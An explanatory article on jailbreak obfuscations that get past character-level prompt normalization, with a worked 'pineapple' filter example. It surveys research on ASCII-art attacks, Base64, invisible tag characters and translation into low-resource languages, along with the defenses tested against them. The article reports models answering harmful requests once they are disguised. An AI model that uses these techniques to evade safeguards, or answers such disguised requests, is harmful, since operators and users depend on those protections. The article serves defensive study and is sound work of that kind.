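# Jailbreak obfuscations that survive character-level normalization

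## What character-level normalization does to a prompt

Character-level normalization rewrites text by fixed character rules so that different encodings of the same text become one string. Companies that run chatbots apply it to users' prompts because a computer can store what looks like one word in many ways. The letters of "pineapple" exist in an ordinary form, in a wide form for East Asian typesetting, in several mathematical styles, and as near-identical characters from other alphabets. A filter that searches for the ordinary spelling misses the others, so a normalizer first converts them to that spelling, without interpreting what the text means.

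Character-level normalization is fast and predictable, but it does not undo disguises that use only ordinary characters. A request can be drawn as a picture in keyboard symbols, translated into Zulu, turned into a word puzzle, split between messages, or paraphrased.

### Refusal training, word filters and guard classifiers

A language model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further on human preferences and feedback from other AI systems. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as helping with fraud.

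Many operators also put checks around the model. The simplest is a word filter, which blocks any prompt that contains a string from a list. A guard classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as harmful or harmless. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors of hostile prompts, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. Such detectors are often small. Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large chatbots have many billions. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, observes that many safeguards still rest on the assumption that detecting explicitly harmful strings controls the risk, and argues that such detection covers only part of the risk.

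A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its safety training or filters should have prevented. One way to build a jailbreak is to obfuscate a request, which means rewriting it so that a safeguard misses its content but the model can still understand it. A request too scrambled for the model to understand may get past the filters, but it won't produce a useful answer.

When Hackett and colleagues rewrote hostile prompts with look-alike letters, invisible characters or full-width letters, detectors classified them as benign at average rates between 44% and 76%. Operators therefore have a good reason to clean the characters before anything else inspects the prompt, as Sarabamoun (2025) recommends in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*.

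### The five steps of a normalizer

A typical normalizer for prompts runs NFKC, confusable mapping, removal of zero-width characters, case folding and whitespace collapse, in that order.

**NFKC.** Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines four normalization forms, and NFKC is the one that folds the most variants into ordinary composed characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes the procedure. A program repeatedly replaces characters with their listed decompositions until nothing decomposes further, sorts accents and other combining marks into a fixed order, and then joins letters and marks into single characters where Unicode has them. The K stands for compatibility, because the decompositions cover characters that differ mainly in presentation. A full-width "ｐ" becomes "p", the single character "ﬁ" becomes "f" and "i", and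 a mathematical bold letter becomes a plain one. Some of these changes alter meaning, such as turning 2⁵ into 25, and the Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

NFKC does not match characters by appearance. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts, but Unicode lists no decomposition that links them, so NFKC leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged. It also keeps zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen, and preserves capitalization. Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings* cautions that normalization cannot eliminate alternate representations entirely.

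Confusable mapping replaces look-alike characters with the letters they imitate. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of these characters in its standard on security mechanisms, which gives the example of "paypal" spelled with a Cyrillic "а". To compare two strings, a program decomposes both, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its entry in the table and decomposes again. If the results match, a reader could confuse the strings.

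The Unicode Consortium built its confusables table for comparing strings and does not intend the output for display. Rewriting text with the table causes problems because it also maps ordinary letters to lookalikes, such as "m" to "rn" and capital "I" to lowercase "l". A program that applied the raw table to "PINEAPPLE" and then lowercased the result would produce "plneapple", which a filter for "pineapple" would miss.

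The order of the steps also matters because the confusables.txt table and NFKC convert 31 characters differently, as the developer paultendo found in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, the table maps the long "ſ" of old printing to "f", which it resembles, while NFKC maps it to "s", the letter it represents. If NFKC runs first, the table's conflicting entries are never used. NFKC already handles another 766 of the entries that lead to a Latin letter or digit, which leaves 605 look-alikes that only the table catches. A sensible normalizer keeps only those 605 entries, so that the mapping never alters an ordinary English letter.

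Even the trimmed table damages other languages, turning the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English "cop". For usernames, paultendo recommends rejecting a name that contains look-alikes instead of rewriting it, but a chatbot cannot reject every message in Russian. The workable arrangement is to give the filter a cleaned copy and the model the original.

**Removal of zero-width characters.** The normalizer then deletes characters that have no visible width, which rejoins banned words that were split by invisible separators. This can also damage legitimate text. In Persian, deleting a zero-width non-joiner can turn the word for "a letter" into the word for "names of", and Malayalam and Sinhala also need such characters for correct spelling. The step does not change visible characters, including hyphens and ordinary spaces.

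**Case folding** turns capitals into lowercase letters, so that one entry in the word list covers "Pineapple" and "PINEAPPLE". *confusable detection without nfkc* (paultendo) describes a team that deliberately folds case after the look-alike step, because folding first loses information about resemblance. For example, the Cyrillic capital "В" looks like a Latin "B", but the lowercase "в" looks nothing like "b". Case folding does not correct misspellings or remove accents.

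Whitespace collapse replaces each run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with a single space. It therefore doesn't change a word whose letters are separated by single spaces.

### A banned word in eight disguises

Suppose a filter bans one word, "pineapple", and checks the text after the normalizer has run. The table shows how three character-level disguises of the word change at each step that affects them. The dot in the last row marks an invisible zero-width space.

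| The user sends | After NFKC | After confusable mapping | After zero-width removal | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ｐｉｎｅａｐｐｌｅ (full-width) | pineapple | pineapple | pineapple | blocks |
| pineаpple (Cyrillic "а") | pineаpple (still Cyrillic) | pineapple | pineapple | blocks |
| pi·ne·apple | pi·ne·apple | pi·ne·apple | pineapple | blocks |

The last two steps change nothing here. Combining all three tricks in one word would not help the user either, because each step processes the previous step's output.

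Next, the user draws the word in ASCII art, which builds large letters out of small symbols. The letter P alone might look like this:

```
####
#  #
####
#
#
```

The remaining disguises are a Zulu translation, a crossword clue, a split between two messages and a description.

| Disguise | The user sends | The normalizer's output | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII art | the P above, then eight more letters | `#### # # #### # #` and so on | passes |
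| Zulu | Uphayinaphu | uphayinaphu | passes |
| Crossword clue | Tree, then orchard fruit: a tropical fruit (9) | tree, then orchard fruit: a tropical fruit (9) | passes |
| Two messages | Pine / Apple | pine / apple | passes |
| Paraphrase | The spiky tropical fruit | the spiky tropical fruit | passes |

Whitespace collapse has flattened the picture into a line from which the model could hardly recover the letter. Sending the model this cleaned copy could therefore stop the attack, but it would also ruin poems, tables and programs in Python, where indentation carries meaning. Even a filter that joined the two messages with a space would get "pine apple", which does not match the banned string.

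### Surviving normalization

NFKC, like the other normalization forms, leaves ASCII text unchanged, which explains most of the second table. ASCII is the set of 128 basic characters that includes the unaccented English letters, the digits and the common punctuation marks. The trimmed confusable table has no entries for ordinary letters and digits, and ASCII contains no zero-width characters to remove, so only case folding and whitespace collapse can change ASCII text. All five disguises in the second table are plain ASCII, so they pass through the normalizer unchanged except for case and spacing.

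Let *N* be the normalizer, *r* the plain request and *d*(*r*) the disguised version. The obfuscation *d* survives normalization if *N*(*d*(*r*)) does not contain *N*(*r*). For the word filter, *r* is "pineapple".

The definition of survival concerns only strings, so a disguise can survive and still fail if the model cannot work it out, the model recognizes the request and refuses, or a guard classifier catches it. Survival also depends on the normalizer. The Cyrillic "а" survives NFKC on its own but not the five steps. "Pinéapple" and "p i n e a p p l e" survive all five, although both are character tricks. Catching them would require further rules that strip accents and close up spaced letters, but those rules would merge distinct words in French and Vietnamese.

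Hackett and colleagues include a technique that writes a message in invisible Unicode tag characters. A normalizer that deletes invisible characters deletes the hidden message, so the filter's copy never contains the plain request and the disguise counts as surviving normalization. If the model receives the original prompt, it still receives the message. Tag characters have little legitimate use in a chat, so an operator can reasonably delete them from the model's copy too, while keeping the invisible joiners that Persian needs.

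### Why a model answers what it would otherwise refuse

An obfuscated prompt that gets past the filter still has to get past the model's refusal training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why that training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The second, mismatched generalization, applies directly to obfuscation. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so the model has abilities that safety training never covered. A prompt that relies on one of these abilities can get an answer without triggering a refusal.

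Their clearest example was Base64, a standard encoding that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 text is ASCII, and it survives the five steps because none of them decodes it. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own safety tests. When the prompts were in plain English, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 none. When they were in Base64, with an instruction to answer in Base64 too, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. These figures are from spring 2023 and are a poor guide to current models, but they still show that a weaker model can be protected by its inability to follow encoded instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% in Base64, and 91% of its replies were classed as unclear.

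Daniel and Pal (2024), in *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, saw a similar pattern with decorative Unicode alphabets. Llama-2-70B and Phi-3 Mini could barely understand a simple question written in styled letters. GPT-4 read the letters easily, but they made it easier to prompt into producing content that its policies forbid. The evidence is mostly individual conversations, and the pattern has exceptions, since Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, could read many of the alphabets. NFKC folds most of the styled letters back to plain text, so a model can be vulnerable to a disguise that a normalizer easily removes.

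The headline figures make the encoding's own contribution look clearer than it is. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, success fell to 9% on GPT-4 and to zero on Claude. They argue that encoding the input matters more than encoding the output, but on GPT-4 encoding only the input succeeded on just one more prompt out of 32 than encoding only the output, and on Claude encoding only the output did better. They also had no access to the models' inner workings or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

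Later work treats the idea as a leading hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for such failures as still not well enough understood, and tries to refine the account by classifying the kinds of text a model sees in each stage of training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combined attacks, suggesting that attacks a model resists individually may succeed together because the combination is further from anything in the safety-training data.

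If the hypothesis is right, a larger model does not solve the problem by itself, because each new ability gives users another way to phrase a request that safety training must then cover. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call safety-capability parity. A filter built on a model that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a Base64 prompt. A normalizer is the extreme case of a less capable safeguard because it does not interpret the prompt at all.

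### Attack success rate

Researchers compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a specified judge. The judge may be a person, a keyword list or another language model, and the choice can greatly change the rate.

Wei and colleagues read the outputs and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They counted an on-topic answer as a success whether or not its content was accurate. Sarabamoun used keyword rules, toxicity scores and pattern matching, with a manual review of borderline cases, and started from only ten base prompts. He reports an average Base64 success rate of 64.3% across seven open models, nearly double what Wei and colleagues found on GPT-4. Since the models, prompts and judging methods all differ, the gap does not show that models became more vulnerable to Base64 between 2023 and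 2025.

Hackett and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity. They count a success when a detector labels a disguised prompt as benign. Their 100% for text hidden inside emoji means that every detector missed every such prompt, but the figure does not measure whether a model would then have produced anything harmful.

The reported success rate also depends on the judge's threshold. If a judge grades answers from 1 to 5, a study that counts scores of 3 and above as harmful will report a higher rate than one that counts only 5s. The number of attempts matters as much. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the best single attack succeeded on 94% of the 32 prompts with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude, but both figures rose to 100% when they counted a prompt as broken if any one of 28 attacks worked. Each prompt in a set of 32 accounts for about three percentage points, so a difference of five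 or six points between two disguises may reflect only two prompts.

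## ASCII art: the ArtPrompt experiments

A drawing of the word "pineapple" gets past a normalizer and a word filter, but a jailbreak also needs a model that understands the drawing and agrees to answer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested both conditions with a jailbreak called ArtPrompt. The attacker replaces the word most likely to trigger a refusal with a drawing of it in keyboard characters and leaves the rest of the request in plain English. A harmless version would ask how to cut the spiky skin off a fresh pineapple and slice it, with "pineapple" drawn in symbols. The model can try to read the drawing, and it can also guess the word from the rest of the sentence.

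### How well the models of 2023 read the drawings

Jiang and colleagues first tested how well models read ASCII art, separately from any attack, with a benchmark called the Vision-in-Text Challenge. One part has 8,424 drawings of single characters, covering 26 letters and ten digits in 234 fonts each. The other has 8,000 drawings of sequences of two to four characters, in ten fonts. An answer counts as accurate only if it gets the whole sequence right. The average match ratio gives partial credit, so answering "a1c" for "a7c" earns two thirds of a point.

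GPT-4 did best, identifying 25.19% of single characters and 3.26% of sequences. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Claude v2 identified between 10% and 14% of single characters. The smallest Llama 2 model identified 1%, which is worse than picking at random among 36 characters. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly.

GPT-3.5 did better when given partial credit, with a match ratio above 50% on sequences, but it identified almost none of them completely. If it had read each character correctly half the time, independently, it would have identified about a quarter of the two-character sequences. The match ratio is therefore weak evidence that it was reading the characters.

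These scores make the attack look unworkable. If a model reads one letter in four correctly and its errors are independent, it would read all nine letters of "pineapple" about four times in a million tries.

### Why poor readers still answered

Jiang and colleagues tested ArtPrompt on five models released in 2023, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. Plain requests succeeded 1% of the time on average. ArtPrompt averaged 36% with a single font, chosen for its high success rate, and 52% in the "ensemble" setting, which allowed any font. The best competing method averaged 28%. The ensemble rates were 78% on GPT-3.5, 76% on Gemini Pro, 52% on Claude v2, 32% on GPT-4 and 20% on Llama 2 7B.

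Repeated tries raise the ensemble figure. Jiang and colleagues count the attack as one round because the attacker can send all the variants at once. In *ArtPerception*, which presents a later attack of the same kind, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say ArtPrompt takes up to 150 queries per request.

The two judges' results also conflicted in places. For one rival method on GPT-3.5, a keyword list classed 70% of all answers as refusals, while the GPT-4 judge gave 54% of all answers the top harm grade. At least 24% of the answers therefore received both labels.

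The choice of font partly explains the attack's success. The benchmark averages over 234 fonts, while the attack used a handful that all the models read relatively well. When Jiang and colleagues switched to fonts that every model read badly, the ensemble success rate fell from 52% to 38%. When they stacked the letters vertically, it fell to 31%. Legibility therefore matters, but the attack kept more than half its success rate with drawings that the models could hardly read. As Jiang and colleagues suggest, the models probably inferred the word from the rest of the sentence, but the researchers did not test this by leaving the drawing out.

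### Perplexity, retokenization and paraphrase

Jiang and colleagues then put three defenses in front of the models.

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Gibberish has high perplexity. Jiang and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and set the limit at the highest value for any plain request in their test set.

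Retokenization randomly skips 20% of the steps that normally join letters into tokens, which breaks words into smaller pieces. In the paraphrase defense, GPT-3.5 rewrites the prompt and the target model receives only the rewritten version.

The table gives the attack success rate in the ensemble setting.

| Defense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude v2 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
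| None | 78% | 32% | 52% | 76% | 20% | 52% |
| Perplexity filter | 78% | 28% | 50% | 76% | 18% | 50% |
| Retokenization | 54% | 56% | 30% | 86% | 32% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 70% | 36% | 8% | 52% | 30% | 39% |

The perplexity filter had little effect. A drawing repeats a few symbols in regular patterns, which a language model may predict easily, and the sentence around it is ordinary English.

Retokenization left the average unchanged because it weakened the attack on GPT-3.5 and Claude and strengthened it on the other three models. On GPT-4 the success rate rose from 32% to 56%, or 12 more requests out of 50. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the spaces retokenization inserts turn the drawing into a new font, which is even less likely to trigger safety measures. Their refusal counts fit this poorly, since by the keyword list GPT-4 answered 98% of the prompts without retokenization and all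 of them with it. But its answers became more harmful, with the average harm grade rising from 3.38 to 4.18. GPT-4 may have recognized the hidden word more often because retokenization split the rows into smaller pieces. Nobody has tested either explanation.

Paraphrasing was the only defense that lowered the average success rate by much. On Claude v2 it cut the rate from 52% to 8%, although Claude refused fewer of the paraphrased prompts than of the originals. GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, probably lost the drawing when it rewrote the prompt, so Claude answered a request that was missing its key word. After paraphrasing, the attack succeeded on two more requests against GPT-4 and five more against Llama 2.

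Yang and colleagues ran the same three defenses on newer models with 160 requests, and the results were again mixed. Their attack succeeded on GPT-4o 41% of the time, which the perplexity filter reduced to 29%, paraphrasing to 38% and retokenization to 40%. On Llama 3 8B, paraphrasing and retokenization both raised the success rate a little. Two guard classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, did better on most models, but with the Azure filter the attack still succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4o and 36% on DeepSeek-V3.

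### Whether better reading makes a model safer

One possible remedy is to teach models to read the drawings. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 60% of their single-character drawings and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose from about 10% to 72%, but the share of its answers with the top harm grade fell only from 72% to 64%, a drop of four requests out of 50. They take this as a sign that such training helps, and expect more from including drawings in pretraining and safety training. The small change isn't surprising, because the fine-tuning only taught the model to name characters and included no examples of refusing a request that contained a drawn word. Fine-tuning of any kind can also weaken a model's refusals.

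Better reading of ASCII art can also help the attacker. The attack by Yang and colleagues first gives the target model a harmless test, reading random letter strings in 20 fonts, and then uses the style that the model read best. On Llama 3 8B, they compared eight combinations of font, layout and prompting, and found that reading accuracy correlated with attack success (*r* = 0.72).

The correlation rose to 0.81 with a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. This measure divides the number of single-character edits needed to correct the model's answer by twice the length of the right string, so "pineabple" for "pineapple" gives an error of 1/18. Neither measure correlated significantly with how often the model refused. This suggests that the drawing gets the prompt past the refusal whether or not the model can read it, and that reading it well makes the answer more useful to the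 attacker. Eight settings on one small model are weak evidence, but the result agrees with the argument by Wei and colleagues that each new ability needs its own safety training.

### Why a normalizer cannot read the drawing

An ASCII drawing consists of characters that NFKC and the trimmed confusable table do not change. The drawn letter exists only in the arrangement of symbols across rows, and a normalizer processes text in sequence without tracking rows and columns. A developer could not add every drawing to a table either, because the benchmark alone has 234 ways to draw each character and an attacker can always invent another.

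Whitespace collapse is the one step that affects the drawing's shape, and it destroys the information that a reader would need. Here are an L and a J:

```
#
#
###
```

```
  #
  #
###
```

Collapsing the whitespace and trimming the leading spaces turns both letters into `# # ###`, so neither the filter nor any other program can tell from the cleaned copy which letter the user drew. Even if the operator also sends the cleaned copy to the model, a drawing that uses a visible character for its background would lose only its line breaks.

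Collapsing the model's copy would also flatten useful diagrams in programming documentation. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models tested answered spatial questions more accurately from an ASCII diagram than from a description in words, and did best with both.

An operator could instead turn the text into an image and run image recognition on it. This may be worth doing, but it is no longer character normalization. A normalizer applies a published table, so it always gives the same result for the same input, and anyone can check that result. An image recognizer estimates what a shape most resembles. Its estimate can change with the font or image size, and a wrong estimate makes the filter check the wrong word.

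### How well models of 2025 and 2026 read ASCII art

In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026), Hua and West measured how often vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, fail to recognize offensive words drawn as ASCII art. They drew 20 offensive words in English and 20 in Chinese, filled the letter shapes with eight kinds of character, and showed the images at ten sizes to eight models. Across all models and sizes, the detection rate was 45% when solid blocks filled the shapes and 6% when cheerful English words did. The models tended to read the small words and miss the large one, a bias that *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) had already described.

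Shrinking the image helped in most cases because it blurs the small characters and leaves the outline. However, the size at which detection failed differed between models, so an operator would have to find it for each one.

The detection rates understate how much of the text the models read. Hua and West asked each model for the mood of the image and counted "negative" as a detection. Gemini 3 Flash read the disguised profanity "8ss" correctly but called the image neutral, which counted as a miss.

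Simpler image matching does not solve the problem either. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 5,135 labelled ASCII pictures for *ASCIIBench* and compared them using CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The comparison could not distinguish most categories of picture from one another.

Models do even worse on random strings. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) proposes ASCII art as a test for telling people from bots, using strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 fonts. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read no string entirely correctly when given the art as text. With images, the best score was 0.16%, from Gemini 3 Flash. On a measure of partial similarity, Gemini 3 Flash scored 39% on text and 55% on images, while GPT-5.2 scored 13% and 28%.

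Chong attributes part of the failure to tokenization. A language model receives text as a single sequence of tokens, and a vertical stroke may end up in a different token on each row, depending on the characters next to it. The model then has trouble lining up the columns.

This test is much harder than ArtPrompt because models can't guess random strings, whereas in ArtPrompt the sentence narrows down the word. Chong did not measure how well people read the same drawings, and expects that training aimed at the task would eventually solve it. The font can matter more than the age of the model. When Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, it read 64.5% of random strings of four to ten letters in its best font and almost none in several others. Models from late 2025 therefore generally read ASCII art poorly, but an attacker needs only one style that works.

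### The same setting with nothing hidden

All of these experiments assume that the drawing works by hiding a word, but *ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that hide nothing. The prompts state the harmful request in plain English, surround it with ASCII characters that form no real picture, and ask for feedback on a piece of art. As a control, the researchers asked the same model the same question directly. They collected 43,113 answers from eleven open-weight models on eight harmful topics. The JailbreakBench classifier judged 62% of the answers to the framed prompts harmful, against 42% of the answers to the direct questions.

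These prompts contain the plain request from the start, so they do not survive normalization in the sense used here. A filter for "pineapple" would block the harmless equivalent without any normalization. The framing gets around refusal training.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from 6 to 32 points, and on a second set of answers the gap was 14 points. With four other harm classifiers, the gap was between 8 and 16 points. It reversed with StrongREJECT, which scores how well an answer serves the question. Gu and colleagues trace most of the reversal to their controls, which were phrased as educational questions and often got helpful answers. The effect also varied widely by model. Framing raised the rate by 46 points on Qwen 3 32B and lowered it by 34 points on Llama 3.2 3B.

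The framed prompts were also almost ten times as long as the controls and contained more detail about what the user wanted, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the artistic framing from that of the extra detail. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a control with the same detail in plain prose.

They also ran ArtPrompt on the same eleven models, and the same classifier classified 36.5% of the answers as harmful. That is below the 42% for direct questions, but the comparison is rough because those questions were phrased educationally. Results varied widely by model. On Gemma 3 27B, ArtPrompt reached 74%, compared with 36% for direct questions, while on Qwen 3 32B it reached 36%, compared with 47%.

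Yang and colleagues found a similar split using the same requests in both conditions. On Llama 3 8B, plain requests succeeded 2% of the time and ASCII-art versions 30%. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 45.0% and 45.6%, so the ASCII art added almost nothing on a model that often answered the plain requests.

Even on models where ArtPrompt helps a great deal, hiding the word may not account for the whole gain. ArtPrompt also gives the model an unusual task, and the results of Gu and colleagues suggest that an unusual setting can weaken refusals even when every word is legible. Jiang and colleagues varied the font, the layout and the number of drawn words, but did not run their prompts with the hidden word typed in plain letters, so it is unclear how much of the 52% came from hiding the word.

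## Translation into low-resource languages

Translation replaces every word of a request, whereas an ASCII drawing hides one word and leaves the rest in plain English. The result is ordinary text that a native speaker might have typed. Translation works best as an obfuscation in a low-resource language, one with little text in the model's training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A large model still learns some Zulu in pretraining, but developers have done most of their refusal training in English.

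### GPT-4 in October 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 without any added jailbreak wording, and translated the answers back into English. Human annotators then labelled each response as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear.

| Language of the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
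|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Any of the four low-resource languages | 79% | 21% | – |

The last row counts a request as answered if it worked in at least one of the four languages, so the headline figure of 79% is the success rate for an attacker who tries all four. If the four attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 84% of the time at these rates, which is close to the observed 79%. A request that failed in Zulu therefore had nearly the usual chance of working in Scots Gaelic. Under the same rule, four mid-resource languages (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew) reached 22% and four high-resource ones (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi) reached 11%.

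The table makes GPT-4 look safer in Hmong and Guarani than it was. Two thirds of the responses in each language were unclear, often because GPT-4 named the language or translated the request into English instead of answering it. In other cases it repeated itself, explained a sensitive word, or misread the request, for example by taking a computer script for the script of a play. GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, the lowest refusal rate for any language. Of the clear responses, 86% were harmful in Hmong, compared with 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani. GPT-4's weak Hmong probably prevented more harmful responses than its safety training did, although Yong and colleagues did not check how many of the unclear responses came from bad translations.

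Wei and colleagues had used Base64 successfully against GPT-4 earlier that year, but it worked on only one of the 520 requests in these tests. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against it. It is much easier to train a model to handle one encoding than dozens of languages.

Deng and colleagues released a second benchmark, MultiJail, in the same month. It contains 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. According to the summary in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), prompts in low-resource languages drew unsafe answers about three times as often as prompts in high-resource ones. The two benchmarks group languages differently. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource, while MultiJail classes it as low-resource. MultiJail includes none of the four languages in the table above.

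### Why a normalizer has nothing to undo

Normalization converts a full-width "ｐ" to "p", but it leaves the Zulu word "uphayinaphu" unchanged because the word is already spelled correctly in ordinary Latin letters. Scots Gaelic also uses accents, but NFKC only joins each accent to its letter.

Stricter character rules would damage the text without revealing the request. In Yoruba, "ọkọ" means husband, "ọkọ̀" means vehicle and "ọkọ́" means hoe. A normalizer that strips the marks turns all three into "oko", which means farm. The filter then receives a less accurate sentence that is still in Yoruba.

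Converting every script to Latin letters could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests if it receives the converted text. Ifebi and colleagues tested requests that they had translated and then respelled phonetically in another script. Aya Expanse 8B, a small multilingual model, failed to refuse 14% of harmful requests in ordinary Korean and 98% of the same requests in romanized Korean. These rates may include unhelpful answers, because any answer that was not a refusal counted as a success for the attacker. The effect also depended on the script. Respelling languages that already use Latin letters, such as French and Yoruba, in another script brought the same model's rate close to zero.

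An operator could add translations to the word list instead. A list of 500 banned words would grow to 100,000 entries across 200 languages, before counting the prefixes and endings that many languages attach to a noun. The longer list would catch "uphayinaphu" but not a request that avoids the listed words.

### How far the gap has closed

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models and collected 81,900 answers in ten languages. On average, 24.5% of answers in low-resource languages were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in the high-resource group, which includes English. The table shows the difference for each model, where a positive number means the model was less safe in the low-resource languages.

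| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | −0.2 and −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | −0.3 and +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 2 9B (Google) | +2.8 and +0.7 |
| Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.1 and −0.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (LG) | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | +17.4 |

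Lee and colleagues write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has a gap within one point, but they report a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The last three models account for the whole average gap, and the other ten average about −0.2 points. Two of those three are small models from 2024, although the paper dates all 13 to 2025 and 2026. The third, Mistral Large 3, is a large, recent model with a clear gap.

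The reported test for the average gap of 2.3 points gives *p* = 0.24, so chance could easily explain the gap. A gap that large would be far beyond chance if the test had treated each of the roughly 57,000 answers in the two groups as independent, so the test probably compared larger units, such as models or languages.

Although the gap closed, more than a fifth of the answers in both groups were unsafe. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers could have trained their models on its prompts. The result is weaker evidence about Hmong or Guarani, which the benchmark does not cover.

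The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* compares English with Korean, which has far more training text than Zulu. One part used 1,235 short, direct requests with no jailbreak wording. Five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English. Five open models complied 6 points more often in Korean, so translation still helped the attacker against them. The closed models' lower compliance in Korean may partly reflect general caution, because models also refused more harmless prompts in Korean, in some cases about twice as many as in English.

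*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu on seven commercial models. Single translated prompts mostly failed. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili. The rate of harmful answers was lowest in English on every model, but the overall effect of language was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089).

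These tests were small. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the prompts whose machine translations scored well above average on three quality measures, which left 47 from MultiJail. DeepSeek's 17% is therefore about eight prompts, and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate gap. The models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025.

Multi-turn conversations, which spread a request across several messages, succeeded far more often. In English, the success rate ranged from 53% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 84% on GPT-4o-mini, so most of the effect came from the multi-turn format rather than the language. Rates in Afrikaans were close to those in English, while Xhosa and Zulu had lower rates and more nonsensical output. The sample was also small, with 55 conversations, all taken from a collection that had already jailbroken a model in English.

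Native speakers then rewrote the opening message and continued the conversations themselves, which raised the average from 59.8% to 75.8% according to the paper's abstract, or from 59.5% to 77.1% according to its conclusion. The gains for Xhosa and Zulu are about 12 and 13 points in the abstract but 28.6% and 30.6% in the conclusion. The conclusion's figures don't match the relative increases calculated from the paper's table either, which are 27% and 26%.

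Marx and Dunaiski attribute the increase to better translation. However, human testers also raised the rate in English, where no translation was needed, by 15 points, more than in Xhosa or Zulu. The testers could adapt each message to the model's last answer, which probably explains much of the improvement.

### Whether models miss the harm or fail to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell which happened.

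In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 44% in low-resource ones. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed rare, at about 10% in the low-resource languages.

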